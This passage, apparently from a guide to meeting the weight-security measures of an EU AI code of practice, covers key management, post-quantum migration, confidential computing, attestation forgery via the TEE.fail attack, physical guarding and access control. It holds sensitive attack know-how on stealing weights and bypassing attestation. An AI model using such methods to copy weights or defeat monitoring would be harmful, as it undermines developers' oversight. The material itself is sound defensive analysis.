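The TPM itself often provides less than 256 bits of security. At the top of each chip's key hierarchy is a wrapping key called the storage root key. In the Linux distribution openSUSE, one template for this key combines the P-256 curve with AES-128, citing guidance from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard. A template in AlmaLinux, another distribution, combines RSA-2048 with AES-128. The chip uses AES-128 to wrap keys for storage, and the curve or RSA when another machine sends it a key. A company that accepts these defaults protects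 its 256-bit data key with 128 bits of security in storage, and with as little as 112 bits when the key is sent to the chip.

The defaults in tpm2-tools, a common set of TPM commands, are AES-128, a 256-bit curve and RSA-2048, but engineers can also request AES-256 or a 521-bit curve, according to its manual, *Algorithm Specifiers*. The longest RSA key listed there has 4,096 bits, so RSA in a TPM cannot get close to 256-bit security. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile for TPM Family 2.0 Level 0* (2024) includes P-521 among its templates for endorsement keys, which identify individual chips. Not every chip supports every option, so the company has to check which ones are supported before it buys 2,000 servers.

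It would be odd to fail a signatory solely because the default settings provide less than 256-bit security, since nobody can try even 2^128 keys. Stealing the data key is more feasible. If the software doesn't encrypt the link between a separate TPM chip and the processor, a burglar with the right equipment can open the server, tap the wires and read the key as the chip releases it. Still, a company that claims 256-bit security in its Model Report should know that the default settings don't provide it.

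### A chip in every server or a central key service

wolfSSL's *wolfTPM Manual* describes two ways in which a TPM protects data. Binding encrypts the data with a key that belongs to one chip, and sealing also ties it to a particular state of the machine. If a thief moves the disk to another computer, or restarts the server with altered software, the TPM will not release the data key. But a thief who takes the whole server may be able to switch it on elsewhere, unaltered, and the chip will release the key as usual.

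A central key service keeps its wrapping keys in hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant computers built to hold many keys. Developers can run their own key service or rent one from a cloud company. A central service makes a stolen server much less useful because the server can no longer reach the service. Staff can cut off a suspicious machine at once, and the service's log shows which server requested which key. A server that runs only the finished model does not need the keys of 39 older checkpoints, so the service can refuse a request for them and raise an alarm.

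Neither a TPM nor a key service protects the weights on a running server that an intruder controls. The intruder can request the data key just as the legitimate program does, or look for it in memory. Taking over the key service does more damage than breaking one TPM, because it lets an attacker unwrap all the keys rather than only those on one machine. A developer that rents storage and a key service from the same cloud company also has to trust that company with both the encrypted weights and the key.

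Both approaches can serve thousands of machines, but they require different kinds of work. In the example fleet with caches, each of the 2,000 TPMs needs its own wrapped copy of the data key. If technicians replace 3% of the motherboards in a year, staff have to set up 60 servers again. A software update can also change a machine's state so that its TPM no longer unseals the key, and a careless update could lock the entire fleet this way.

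A central service is under the most strain during a mass restart, when many servers request keys at once. If it can unwrap 1,000 keys a second and each server needs one data key, all 2,000 servers have their keys within two seconds. If each 64-megabyte piece had its own data key, the same restart would take about 31 million requests and nearly nine hours. The service also needs backups in several places, since servers that depend on it cannot load weights while it is down.

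A TPM and a central key service work well together. The TPM proves the server's identity and state to the key service, which then releases the data key, and the TPM wraps that key for the local cache. RAND asks for a key management system from SL2 upwards, and TPMs alone would not provide one because each chip covers only its own server. The Code names the TPM but not the central service, so a signatory that uses only a key service is replacing part of the listed control and has to justify that to the AI Office.

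### The discoveries of late 2026

The equivalent strengths in the table hold only if attackers know nothing better than the best published attacks, and events in November and December 2026 made that less certain. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies nevertheless brought forward their own switch to those standards, from several years away to the first half of 2027.

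They had already told the US government. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. On the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies stated that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA did not identify any algorithm as broken. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a blunter reading from Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, who had been briefed: "Assume anything that uses RSA or Elliptic Curve cryptography." If Prince is right, nobody outside a small group knows how many bits of security P-521 still has.

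New research that week also affected ML-KEM, which relies on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers that saw the work in advance, assessed it in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack needs a large quantum computer and, against ML-KEM at its current sizes, takes vastly more computation than older attacks that were already far out of reach. However, making the keys longer adds much less protection against quantum attacks than cryptographers had believed. The panel expects improvements to the attack soon but can't tell whether they will make ML-KEM easier to break in practice. On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards after assessing Anthropic's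 results, and it too called for a faster switch, starting with high-risk systems.

CIRG recommends the highest security level that an application can support, which for key exchange is ML-KEM-1024. It also encourages hybrids, which combine algorithms from different branches of mathematics. According to NIST's 2024 draft, hybrids are designed to stay secure as long as one of their parts does, but they add complexity. A company could combine ML-KEM-1024 with P-521. ML-KEM would still protect the weights if the secret discoveries turn out to break elliptic curves, and P-521 may still protect them if someone breaks ML-KEM. The hybrid that web browsers commonly use, X25519 with ML-KEM-768, does not reach 256 bits of security. The 3,072-bit RSA that the NSA suggests as a stopgap for systems that cannot switch yet also falls short.

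Companies should also be able to replace an algorithm quickly if it fails. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats this ability as the main measure of readiness, ahead of confidence in any one algorithm. For weights, it depends mostly on software, because two-layer encryption lets a company change how it delivers data keys without changing the stored files. TPMs are harder to change because they are physical chips. The NSA warned that equipment bought without quantum-resistant protection might need costly replacement, and a company with 2,000 servers could have 2,000 chips to replace. The switch may be easier for cloud customers, because the cloud providers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle are among the eight companies that promised to support it in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

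### Recording now and decrypting later

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and wait for a way to read it. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. If the example developer copies its 40 checkpoints from one region to the other two, it sends 80 terabytes over long-distance lines, which an eavesdropper could store on four 20-terabyte drives. The developer cannot protect a recording by changing keys or re-encrypting the originals.

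This matters more the longer the weights stay valuable. NIST's draft gives a rule known as Mosca's theorem. If data must stay secret for *X* years and the switch to new algorithms takes *Y* years, the organisation has to start before *X* + *Y* exceeds the time until an attack becomes possible. For example, if weights are worth stealing for two years and a switch started now takes six months, an attack that arrives within two and a half years would expose a transfer made just before the switch ends. State secrets can stay sensitive for decades, whereas weights lose their value to a thief once somebody publishes a better model. The recorded traffic is therefore a smaller problem than it would be for an intelligence agency, but the time until an attack is now harder to guess, because the discovery of an attack that works on ordinary computers could come before a quantum one.

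The developer should switch its key-service connections to post-quantum key exchange first. If the weights are already encrypted with AES-256 when they travel, an attacker who records them still needs the data key, and would most likely get it from a recording of the connection that carried it. Connections that protect weights with only a session key are just as urgent. Digital signatures can normally come later, according to NIST's draft, because a future attack can't fake a login that has already taken place. That is less reassuring when nobody knows when the first practical attack will come, and a forged signature could let an impostor request the keys directly.

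A developer can avoid public-key methods between a few sites. NIST's key-management draft allows a trusted courier to deliver keys by hand. Three data centres could receive 256-bit wrapping keys this way, then use AES-256 to protect every data key they send each other. An attacker who recorded the traffic would then have no public-key exchange to break. Delivering keys by hand to 2,000 servers would be laborious, but a company could install a key in each server before it enters the data centre.

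### How keys get out

Attackers rarely need to break the encryption, because companies often leave keys where someone can read them. An engineer may paste a data key into a script, or a program may write it to a log when reporting an error. When a server crashes, the saved copy of its memory can contain both the data key and the weights. Software can find many passwords and access tokens in code because they follow known formats, and Wiz used this kind of search to find the leaks at AI companies. A data key is 32 random bytes, so it is much harder to find this way. It is safer for the key service to give data keys only to programs, so that no person ever sees one.

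Companies also store data keys beside the data they protect, which defeats the encryption unless the keys are wrapped. Less obviously, a server may hold the encrypted weights on its disk together with a saved password for the key service, or a nightly backup may include both the weights and the database of keys. One administrator may also control both the storage and the key service, so an attacker who hijacks that account gets the weights and the keys. The company should check whether any one account, backup or building gives access to both the weights and the keys, and put different people in charge of each.

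Emergency access is harder to arrange safely. Losing a wrapping key can destroy years of work, so companies keep a way to recover it, often an account that can unwrap every key. That account is worth more to a thief than any single server. Splitting the recovery key among several people is better. With Shamir's secret sharing, a method from 1979, software can hide the key in a curve that any three points determine and give five people one point each. Any three of them can rebuild the key, but two learn nothing about it. The company can therefore recover the key when two people are unavailable, and a thief has to corrupt or rob three. Giving each model its own wrapping key and recovery shares limits what three dishonest employees can open.

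Recovery copies also make deletion harder. A company that erases an old model by destroying its data key also has to destroy every wrapped copy of that key, including those in backups, or the wrapping key that opens them. Otherwise anyone with emergency access can restore the model. If the 2,000 caches share one data key, destroying it everywhere would disable the whole fleet. To retire a single server, staff can instead clear its TPM, which makes the copy on that server's disk unreadable and leaves the other 1,999 running.

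## Protecting weights in memory, in use and inside the data centre

Encryption protects the weights only until somebody uses them. A processor cannot do useful arithmetic on numbers encrypted in the usual way, so the server has to decrypt the weights before it runs the model, and anyone who can read its memory at that point can copy them. Methods exist for computing on data while it stays encrypted, but they are far too slow for a large language model. Points (4) to (6) of Appendix 4.2 cover this exposed stage.

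### How decrypted weights reach a disk

Under point (4), companies may decrypt weights only for "legitimate use" and only into non-persistent memory, such as a server's working memory. The Code does not define legitimate use. Running, training, testing and compressing a model clearly qualify, but decrypting a spare copy into a shared folder to save time later does not.

Even if a program decrypts weights only into memory, they can end up on disk, because other software copies memory to disk for unrelated purposes.

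| Route | How it happens | How to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap file | The operating system moves parts of memory to disk when memory runs short | Turn swapping off, or encrypt the swap file with a key that disappears at shutdown |
| Crash dump | The system saves its memory to disk after a fault | Turn dumps off on servers that hold weights, or encrypt them |
| Temporary file | The loading program expects an ordinary file, so a script decrypts one to disk first | Decrypt into a file system that exists only in memory |
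| Converted copy | Software rearranges the weights to suit a particular chip and saves the result for the next start | Encrypt the saved result, or don't save it |
| Snapshot | The host saves the whole memory of a virtual machine to back it up or move it | Forbid snapshots of machines that hold weights |

These fixes depend on each other. For example, the system can still write the contents of an in-memory file system to the swap file if swapping is on. The weights pass through the server's main memory on their way to the GPUs, the specialised chips that run the model. Most of the leaks in the table start in main memory, so the loading program should erase the weights there as soon as it has copied them to the GPUs.

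A training program writes weights to disk every time it saves a checkpoint. It should encrypt each piece of the checkpoint in memory first, so that the disk never holds a readable version.

A software update can easily undo settings like these, so they are worth testing. Staff can load a dummy model filled with a recognisable pattern onto a spare server, force a crash and search the disks for the pattern.

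Data can remain in memory briefly after the power goes off. RAND's sources on physical attacks include a 2008 Princeton study in which researchers recovered encryption keys from memory chips after cutting the power. This attack requires physical access to the machine, which is one reason why point (4) depends on the control of premises in point (6).

### What a trusted execution environment adds

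The administrator of an ordinary server can read everything in its memory, and so can an intruder who hijacks the administrator's account. On a rented server, the cloud company can too, because it controls the hypervisor, the program that divides one server into several virtual machines. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists the hypervisor, the host's operating system, other customers and people with physical access among the people and software that might read the weights while a model is running.

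Confidential computing, the control in point (5), uses a trusted execution environment to shut most of them out. Intel's version, TDX, and AMD's, SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts that machine's memory with keys that the hypervisor and the host's operating system never have. It can also provide attestation, which is signed proof of what software the virtual machine started with. NVIDIA first built confidential computing into its Hopper GPUs and kept it in the Blackwell generation, according to its white paper on the two designs. The newer Rubin chips have the third version, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*.

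The host can switch off a confidential virtual machine or delete its files, but any of the machine's memory that it saves to a swap file or snapshot stays encrypted. This encryption does not cover files that the virtual machine itself writes, so engineers still have to turn off crash dumps inside it or encrypt them.

Security experts interviewed for RAND's 2024 report agreed overwhelmingly that confidential computing was the next step for protecting weights, although it was not yet ready for production. RAND placed it at SL4, with three conditions. The environment must resist physical attacks, which GPU versions did not do at the time. The key to the weights must originate inside the environment and stay there. The environment must also run only audited, signed code that outputs only the model's answers. The Code's minimum is closer to SL3, so its confidential computing measure comes from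 one level higher, but applies only "as appropriate".

### A confidential start-up, step by step

Suppose one of the 2,000 servers in the example fleet starts up in confidential mode. The details differ between manufacturers, but the sequence with an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs is roughly this:

1. The hypervisor creates a confidential virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory and computes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
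2. The GPUs start in confidential mode, and the driver inside the virtual machine opens an encrypted connection to each of them. One virtual machine can control several GPUs in this way, as *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) explains.
3. The virtual machine creates a fresh pair of keys, one public and one private, and contacts the company's key service. The service replies with a random number, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old proof.
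4. The processor signs a statement that contains the software fingerprint, the random number and the public key. Each GPU signs a report on its own identity and state.
5. The key service checks that the signatures trace back to Intel and NVIDIA, that the chips' built-in software is up to date, and that the fingerprint matches a program on the company's approved list.
6. If everything matches, the service encrypts the data key with the virtual machine's public key, so that only this virtual machine can open it.
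7. The virtual machine fetches the encrypted weights, decrypts them in protected memory and passes them to the GPUs over the encrypted connections. It then erases the data key and its own copy of the weights.

If the server fails an attestation check, it gets no key and cannot load the model. Attestation therefore controls access to the weights as well as giving auditors a record, but only if the key service cannot release the key without it. An emergency setting that skips the checks during an outage would let an unverified server get the key.

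The sequence does not quite meet RAND's condition on keys, because the data key comes from a service outside the protected environment. A central service is hard to avoid when 2,000 servers need the same file. The company can get closer to RAND's condition by running the key service in its own trusted execution environment.

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the approved software has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the server will still pass every check. Anyone who can add a program to the approved list can obtain the weights by approving one that copies them out, so a change to the list should need at least two people. An AI agent that can run its own code should not do so inside the virtual machine that holds its weights, because that code would already be inside the protected environment.

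### What it costs to run a model this way

Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, ran the same jobs with and without confidential mode on one server with eight NVIDIA B200 GPUs, from the Blackwell generation. The table gives a selection of their results, with the slowdown measured as the drop in tokens per second for models that answer requests and as the extra time per step for training.

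| Model | Workload | GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion weights | 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 2,048 out | 4 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | The same | 8 | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | The same, but with answers of only 256 tokens | 8 | 14% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 16 requests at once, 32,768 tokens in and 2,048 out | 8 | None measurable |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | Up to 32 requests at once, 1,024 tokens in and 256 out, adapted software | 1 | Under 1% |
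| Qwen3, 8 billion weights | 16 to 64 requests at once, standard software | 1 | 34% to 39% |
| A model with 41 billion weights | Training with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
| The same model | Training with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |
| A mixture-of-experts model with about 43 billion weights | Training | 8 | 11% |

Confidential mode hardly slows the arithmetic inside the GPUs. The delays come from communication. Each command from the main processor to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer because it crosses an encrypted channel. In a test program that sent 181 commands for each step of text generation, a step took 2.4 times as long in confidential mode. When Asad and Grunseid bundled the commands into one, it took only 4% longer. Traffic between GPUs also slows down, by 10% to 18% depending on the method. Better software cannot remove this slowdown, which affects large models because they need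 several GPUs that constantly exchange results.

The loss of more than a third on the small Qwen3 model was a software problem. The serving program normally copies each finished token back to the main processor while the GPU works on the next one, but in confidential mode the GPU had to wait for the copy. Moving the copying to a separate worker removed nearly all the loss in Asad and Grunseid's tests, but this change was not yet standard in the main serving programs in June 2026. A company that switches on confidential mode without it could wrongly blame the hardware.

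The example fleet of 2,000 servers would need 62 more to keep the same output after a 3% loss, and 1,077 more after a 35% loss. Most companies would refuse to add that many. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* puts performance at 98% of normal, close to Asad and Grunseid's better results. NVIDIA sells the chips, so its figure is best read as what a well-tuned system can reach. On the older H100, *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports a fairly steady gap in throughput, and the larger of its two models could reach its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. An average loss can therefore understate how many spare servers a company needs at busy times.

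Loading the weights is much slower in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid measured between 3.5 and 10 gigabytes a second from main memory to a GPU, compared with about 52 without protection. If eight GPUs each load an eighth of a one-terabyte model at the same time, loading takes 13 to 36 seconds instead of 2.4. This delay happens only once per start and is small beside the 80 seconds or more that the server needs to fetch the file over the network. Slow loading matters much more for a server that keeps switching between models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues tested that case on an H100 in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) and found that throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode.

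### Training across many servers

The training results come from a single server, whereas the largest models train on thousands. GPUs in different servers normally send data to each other directly through their network cards. Confidential mode on current hardware blocks this, so the data has to pass through both servers' main processors.

Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this detour slows training, but their other numbers allow a rough estimate. A 400-gigabit network card can carry 50 gigabytes a second, while the encrypted link between processor and GPU manages about 10. If each GPU had to exchange 20 gigabytes in every training step, the exchange would take at least 2 seconds instead of 0.4. Engineers can overlap some of the exchange with other work, but a fivefold slowdown in the busiest part of the network is much larger than the 1% to 3% that a well-configured server loses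 when it answers requests.

A new standard called TDISP should remove the detour by letting GPUs and network cards join the protected environment directly. Tinfoil (2026) writes on its company blog that it expects TDISP to solve part of the problem once software such as the Linux kernel supports it. NVIDIA's Rubin systems also extend encryption to a whole rack, according to VentureBeat. The version it describes has 72 GPUs, enough for a lot of fine-tuning. A training run that fills a data centre would still have to send data between racks, and confidential computing has so far been proven for running large models but not for creating them.

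### Physical attacks on protected memory

In October 2025, researchers showed that somebody with access to the machine can defeat the protection. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, watched the traffic between a server's processor and its memory using second-hand equipment that cost under $1,000. Earlier work had put the price at around $170,000. The team extracted the keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations, from machines that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They also recovered signing keys from virtual machines protected by the latest version of AMD's SEV-SNP.

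With the Intel keys, the team could forge proof that a computer was running protected software when it was not. They could also get past NVIDIA's attestation by presenting a GPU report from a different computer as their own. They passed the checks while running AI workloads with no protection. The attack requires physical access to the hardware and, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes, control of the host's operating system. A cloud company's own technicians and administrators could have both.

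WireTap and Battering RAM, two attacks published a few weeks before TEE.fail, worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. The Hacker News (2025) describes TEE.fail as the first to succeed against DDR5, which current servers use, so replacing older servers no longer protects against this kind of attack.

SecurityWeek reported that Intel and AMD responded to all three attacks in much the same way, saying that their products are not designed to stop an attacker who has physical access. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* adds that AMD plans no update and that Intel cannot fix its memory encryption through an update. The weakness comes from a design choice. Intel's earlier technology for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, and Intel gave up some of that strength in the server version to protect up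 to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a company it trusts, but less so for a developer whose Security Goal has to cover insiders. An outside team with a budget of €1 million could also easily afford the equipment, so protection of the weights depends on how hard it is to reach a server.

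Forged attestation makes the problem worse because the attacker doesn't have to open one of the developer's servers. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor would also accept a forgery made with keys from a second-hand server the attacker owns, provided the attacker can reach the service over the network. Chuang and colleagues recommend releasing secrets only to specific processors in places known to be secure. Some blockchain projects, which let strangers contribute computers, are already adopting such checks. A model developer is better placed to do so because its register of copies already lists the servers by serial number. It can record each processor's identity when the server arrives, refuse all others, and remove a processor from the list before the machine leaves the building for repair or disposal.

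After that, an attacker has to get access to one of the 2,000 listed machines. Installing equipment inside a server normally requires switching it off, so the key service can withhold keys from any machine that went offline without explanation until someone has looked inside it.

### Guarding the building

Point (6) allows only people who need access to enter data centres and "other sensitive working environments", and requires regular inspections for intruders and unauthorised devices. The latter environments presumably include offices where staff work directly with the weights. The Code sets no number of doors, guards or inspections, but RAND gives figures that are useful for filling this gap.

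| Level | Entry | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Guards at the data centre; only authorised people enter, and the company restricts and records visits | No specific rule |
| SL3 | At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints on every path from a public space to the machines, at all times | Frequent sweeps for intruders, for example every hour, and thorough sweeps for devices, for example every month |
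| SL4 | Guards and digital systems on every route, so that no one or two people can reach the weights without further approval | As SL3, with a record of every entry and a ban on phones, laptops and USB sticks near the machines |

The SL3 rule is demanding because it covers "every path", including fire exits, roof hatches and the corridor that the cleaners use. A data centre may have two checkpoints at its entrance but only one roller door at its loading bay. RAND also recommends hiring testers to try to get in.

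If each round takes 20 minutes, hourly sweeps take only eight hours a day, or one guard's shift. Cameras can do part of the job, but they can be hacked. RAND cites the breach of the security company Verkada, which exposed 150,000 cameras in places such as Tesla factories and jails. RAND also cites masked thieves who stormed a data centre in Chicago in 2007. Two locked doors may only delay such attackers, so someone has to be ready to respond to the alarm.

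Sweeps for devices take more skill. A technician who spends five minutes on each of the 2,000 servers needs 167 hours, roughly a month of full-time work. Five minutes is enough to check for unfamiliar cables and broken seals, but not to inspect every memory slot. A device planted the day after a monthly sweep could stay in place for weeks, so sweeps only limit how long an attack can last. To prevent one, the company has to stop people from opening the servers, using locked racks, alarms on the cases and a rule that technicians work in pairs.

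### When a cloud company owns the servers

A developer that rents its servers cannot post its own guards in the cloud company's building. This does not matter at SL2, because RAND counts the data centres of standard cloud companies as sufficient. At SL3, RAND requires the developer or a high-end professional security service to handle physical security, and explicitly rules out leaving it to the building's owner.

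It is unclear how RAND's rule applies to a large cloud company, which may own the building and employ better guards than any AI developer could. The rule seems aimed at ordinary landlords, for whom a break-in at one tenant's servers is a minor problem. Cloud companies sometimes rent space from such landlords, so a developer should find out who employs the guards, since it may be a third company that is unaware of the developer.

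Signatories to the Code promise to protect the weights wherever they are and cannot pass that duty on, so the contract has to secure any protection the developer cannot provide itself. It should name the rooms that hold the servers, limit which technicians may enter them, set the interval between sweeps, give the developer the records and let it send its own inspectors. At RAND's SL4, the developer's hardware needs at least a separate room, which also makes sweeps more practical because inspectors don't have to search other customers' machines.

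In a rented data centre, confidential computing and physical security cover each other's weaknesses. Memory encryption keeps out the cloud company's remote administrators, who may number in the thousands and whom physical barriers cannot stop. Locks and inspections keep out the much smaller number of people who could open a server. The combination fails if the same person has both remote administrative access and physical access to the servers, so the developer should ask the cloud company to assign these roles to different people.

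### What "as appropriate" leaves open

Of these three controls, only confidential computing is qualified by "as appropriate". According to the chapter's recitals, appropriate measures will often have to match at least the state of the art, which under the glossary goes beyond what other providers already accept as best practice. A company therefore cannot justify omitting confidential computing simply because its competitors do not use it.

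The case for confidential computing is clearest when a finished model runs on rented servers. The hardware exists, the overhead can be as low as 1% to 3%, and without it the cloud company's administrators can read the weights. A developer with its own data centres has a somewhat better argument for leaving it out, but not a very good one, because a rogue administrator or a hacker who takes over the host is just as dangerous there.

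For a training run across thousands of GPUs, a company can reasonably say that confidential computing is not yet suitable. Research is harder to judge. Confidential mode disables the tools that engineers use to see what a GPU is doing, because those tools could leak protected data. Researchers who rewrite their programs several times a day would also need a new approval for each version. A network with no outside connections may suit this work better. NVIDIA's GPUs from before Hopper do not support confidential computing, so it may be better to run the most dangerous models only on newer ones.

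The objective of point (5) has no qualifier, so it applies despite these arguments. A company that does not use confidential computing on its training cluster must find another way to stop an administrator from copying the weights out of memory.

It is less clear how much a company has to explain if it omits this control. Because the control applies only where appropriate, the company could claim that leaving it out is not a departure. It could then drop the most technically demanding of the ten controls without the justification that a departure normally requires. The company would still have to describe all its security measures and how they meet the Security Goal, so the AI Office could notice the omission and ask about it.

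An answer that is sound today may also become outdated. Signatories generally have to update the Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months, and NVIDIA's hardware is changing nearly as quickly. Once GPUs in different servers can exchange data directly in confidential mode, developers will find it much harder to argue that confidential computing does not suit large training runs.

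## Deciding which people and programs may reach the weights

An attacker who takes over an engineer's account can reach whatever that engineer can reach, even if the company has encrypted its copies and guarded its buildings well. Point (1) of Appendix 4.3 therefore reserves access to the weights for "required software and persons". The company must authorise each of them explicitly, enforce this with multi-factor authentication and check the permissions at least every six months. Point (4) calls for a limit on the number of people with non-hardened access, meaning access through an interface that does nothing to hinder them from copying the weights out.

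Samwald and colleagues give no number for that limit. A signatory could set it at 20 people or at 500, as long as it can show that the figure fits its Security Goal.

### Six kinds of access

A customer who chats with a model and an engineer who copies it to a new data centre both use the weights, but only the engineer could easily steal them. A company needs to distinguish these kinds of access before it can decide who needs which. The table lists them with the upper limits RAND proposes at SL3.

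| Kind of access | What the holder can do | Who typically needs it | RAND's ceiling at SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | Send text to the model and read its answers | Customers and most staff | None |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Send training data and test the result, while the weights stay on the server | Researchers who adapt models | No number, but only trusted researchers |
| Running any code beside the weights, with a cap on output | Carry out experiments whose results are small | Researchers with unusual experiments | 100 people |
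| Direct access on an isolated network | Do anything with the weights, on computers without outside connections | Engineers who trace difficult faults | 50 people |
| Copying | Make complete new copies | A few infrastructure engineers | 20 people |
| Managing access | Grant permissions, or change the programs that read the weights | Security and platform engineers | No number |

Companies easily overlook engineers who have no permission to open the weights file but can edit the program that loads it. Such an engineer could add a line that sends a copy elsewhere. RAND therefore treats changes to any code that can access the weights, or that affects their security, as sensitive in the same way as opening the weights. Appendix 4.4 of the Code similarly requires background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights, or who can get into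 the systems that manage that access. The company can therefore also use its list of authorised people to identify whom to screen.

### How many people is too many

RAND's three ceilings don't translate directly into the Code's limit. The 100 people who work through an interface with capped output would not count toward it, because the Code gives such an interface as an example of hardening. The 20 who can copy the weights clearly would count. The 50 on the isolated network might or might not, because the sealed room stops them from taking the weights away but the software does not. The comparable RAND figure is therefore between 20 and 70 people.

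The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorised to access the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. At SL2, RAND would allow the whole relevant development team access.

Limiting the number of people with access reduces the risk, as does limiting the number of copies of the weights. If each authorised person has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of stealing the weights or losing control of their account, the chance of at least one such event is about 2% with 20 people, 7% with 70 and 39% with 500. These figures assume that the risks are independent, but they are not fully so, since one phishing campaign can catch several people at once. Removing people's access can also slow research, since they may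 then have to wait for a colleague. RAND proposes giving most researchers a restricted interface that still lets them do their work.

A company also has to decide whether to count people as having access if they don't have it now but could get it by asking. If 12 engineers hold a permission and 300 may request one, an attacker can choose among 300 accounts. A version of Anthropic's safety policy, quoted in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, puts insiders who can request time-limited access to systems that process weights in the same class as those who have permanent access. Counting both groups is safer, although the company can refuse a request.

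### From request to removal

"Explicitly authorising" rules out the common shortcut of giving a permission to a whole department. If the group "research" can read the weights, everybody who joins the department later can read them too, without anyone having decided that they should. Narrow roles are still useful. A role such as "fine-tunes Model A" can carry a fixed set of permissions, and the company then decides person by person who gets the role.

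Suppose an engineer has to find out why the finished model in the example fleet gives corrupted answers on some servers. She files a request that names the model, the kind of access, the reason and an end date 14 days away. Her manager confirms that she needs the access, and the person responsible for the weights checks whether a more restricted kind would do. The system then creates a permission that expires automatically on the end date. Each time she uses it, a log that she cannot edit records her name, her computer, the model and what she did. If she needs more time to find the fault, she has to file a new request.

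RAND's SL3 follows the same principle. Nobody has persistent access, and people must renew their permissions periodically. Employees with access to the weights also go through extensive screening every six months. A company could combine this screening with the Code's six-monthly check.

### Proving who is logging in

Multi-factor authentication combines different kinds of proof, usually a password and something the person carries. The Code does not specify which kinds, so a password plus a code sent by text message would satisfy its wording. RAND accepts that combination only at SL1. A criminal can persuade a phone company to move a victim's number to a new SIM card and then receive the codes. RAND cites press coverage of a ring accused of stealing $400 million in cryptocurrency from a US company through such swaps. Phone apps that ask the user to approve each login are vulnerable to MFA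 bombing, in which attackers send repeated requests until the victim taps "yes" to make them stop. NIST's web post *Back to the Future* describes this trick as well documented.

From SL2 upwards, RAND requires hardware security keys, which are small plug-in devices that follow the FIDO standard. When an engineer registers a key, it creates a secret number that never leaves the device and gives the company's server a matching public number. At each login, the server sends a random challenge, the browser adds the site's address, and the key signs both once the engineer touches it. If she is on a fake site, the signature covers the wrong address and the real server rejects it, so the thief can't use it to log in.

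RAND also wants a fresh touch of the key for every sensitive action, or at least for any action that comes more than, say, 60 seconds after the last one. An engineer working with the weights without a break could have to touch the key up to 480 times in an eight-hour day, and would soon do it without thinking. The rule makes sense only where people handle the weights directly on occasion and leave long jobs to programs.

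A security key doesn't protect against malicious software already running on the engineer's laptop, because the intruder can wait for the engineer to log in and then use the open session. The server should therefore also check that the laptop is a managed device and end sessions after a few hours.

### Programs that cannot touch a key

As worded, point (1) applies multi-factor authentication to software as well as to people. A program that restarts unattended cannot approve a login on a phone or touch a hardware key. The nearest equivalent is to require two independent proofs, one of the machine and one of the program running on it. The Code does not specify this, so a signatory would do well to explain its reading in the Model Report.

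In the example fleet, a server could obtain the weights like this:

1. Engineers review the serving program, and the build system signs the finished version.
2. The server checks the signature before it starts the program, and refuses to start anything unsigned.
3. A small helper program on the server examines the running program and reports its fingerprint to a central identity service. The server's TPM proves which machine the report comes from.
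4. The identity service issues a certificate that names this program on this server and is valid for one hour.
5. The serving program presents the certificate to the weight store, which checks whether this program may read this model.
6. The helper fetches a new certificate before the old one runs out.

SPIFFE, an open standard for giving programs such identities, works in roughly this way. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from NIST, lists it among the standards under consideration. Each program needs its own identity. If the serving program, the backup program and the test system share one, the log can't show which of them read the weights, and the company can't block one without blocking all three.

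Removing a program's permission only stops it from fetching the weights again. A server that has already loaded them keeps them in memory, so staff also have to stop the program.

Many companies give a program a permanent password, called an API key, instead of a short-lived certificate, and store it in a settings file. NIST points out that such keys don't prove who is using them and often turn up unprotected in these files and in logs. A thief who finds a one-hour certificate in last month's log can't use it because it has expired.

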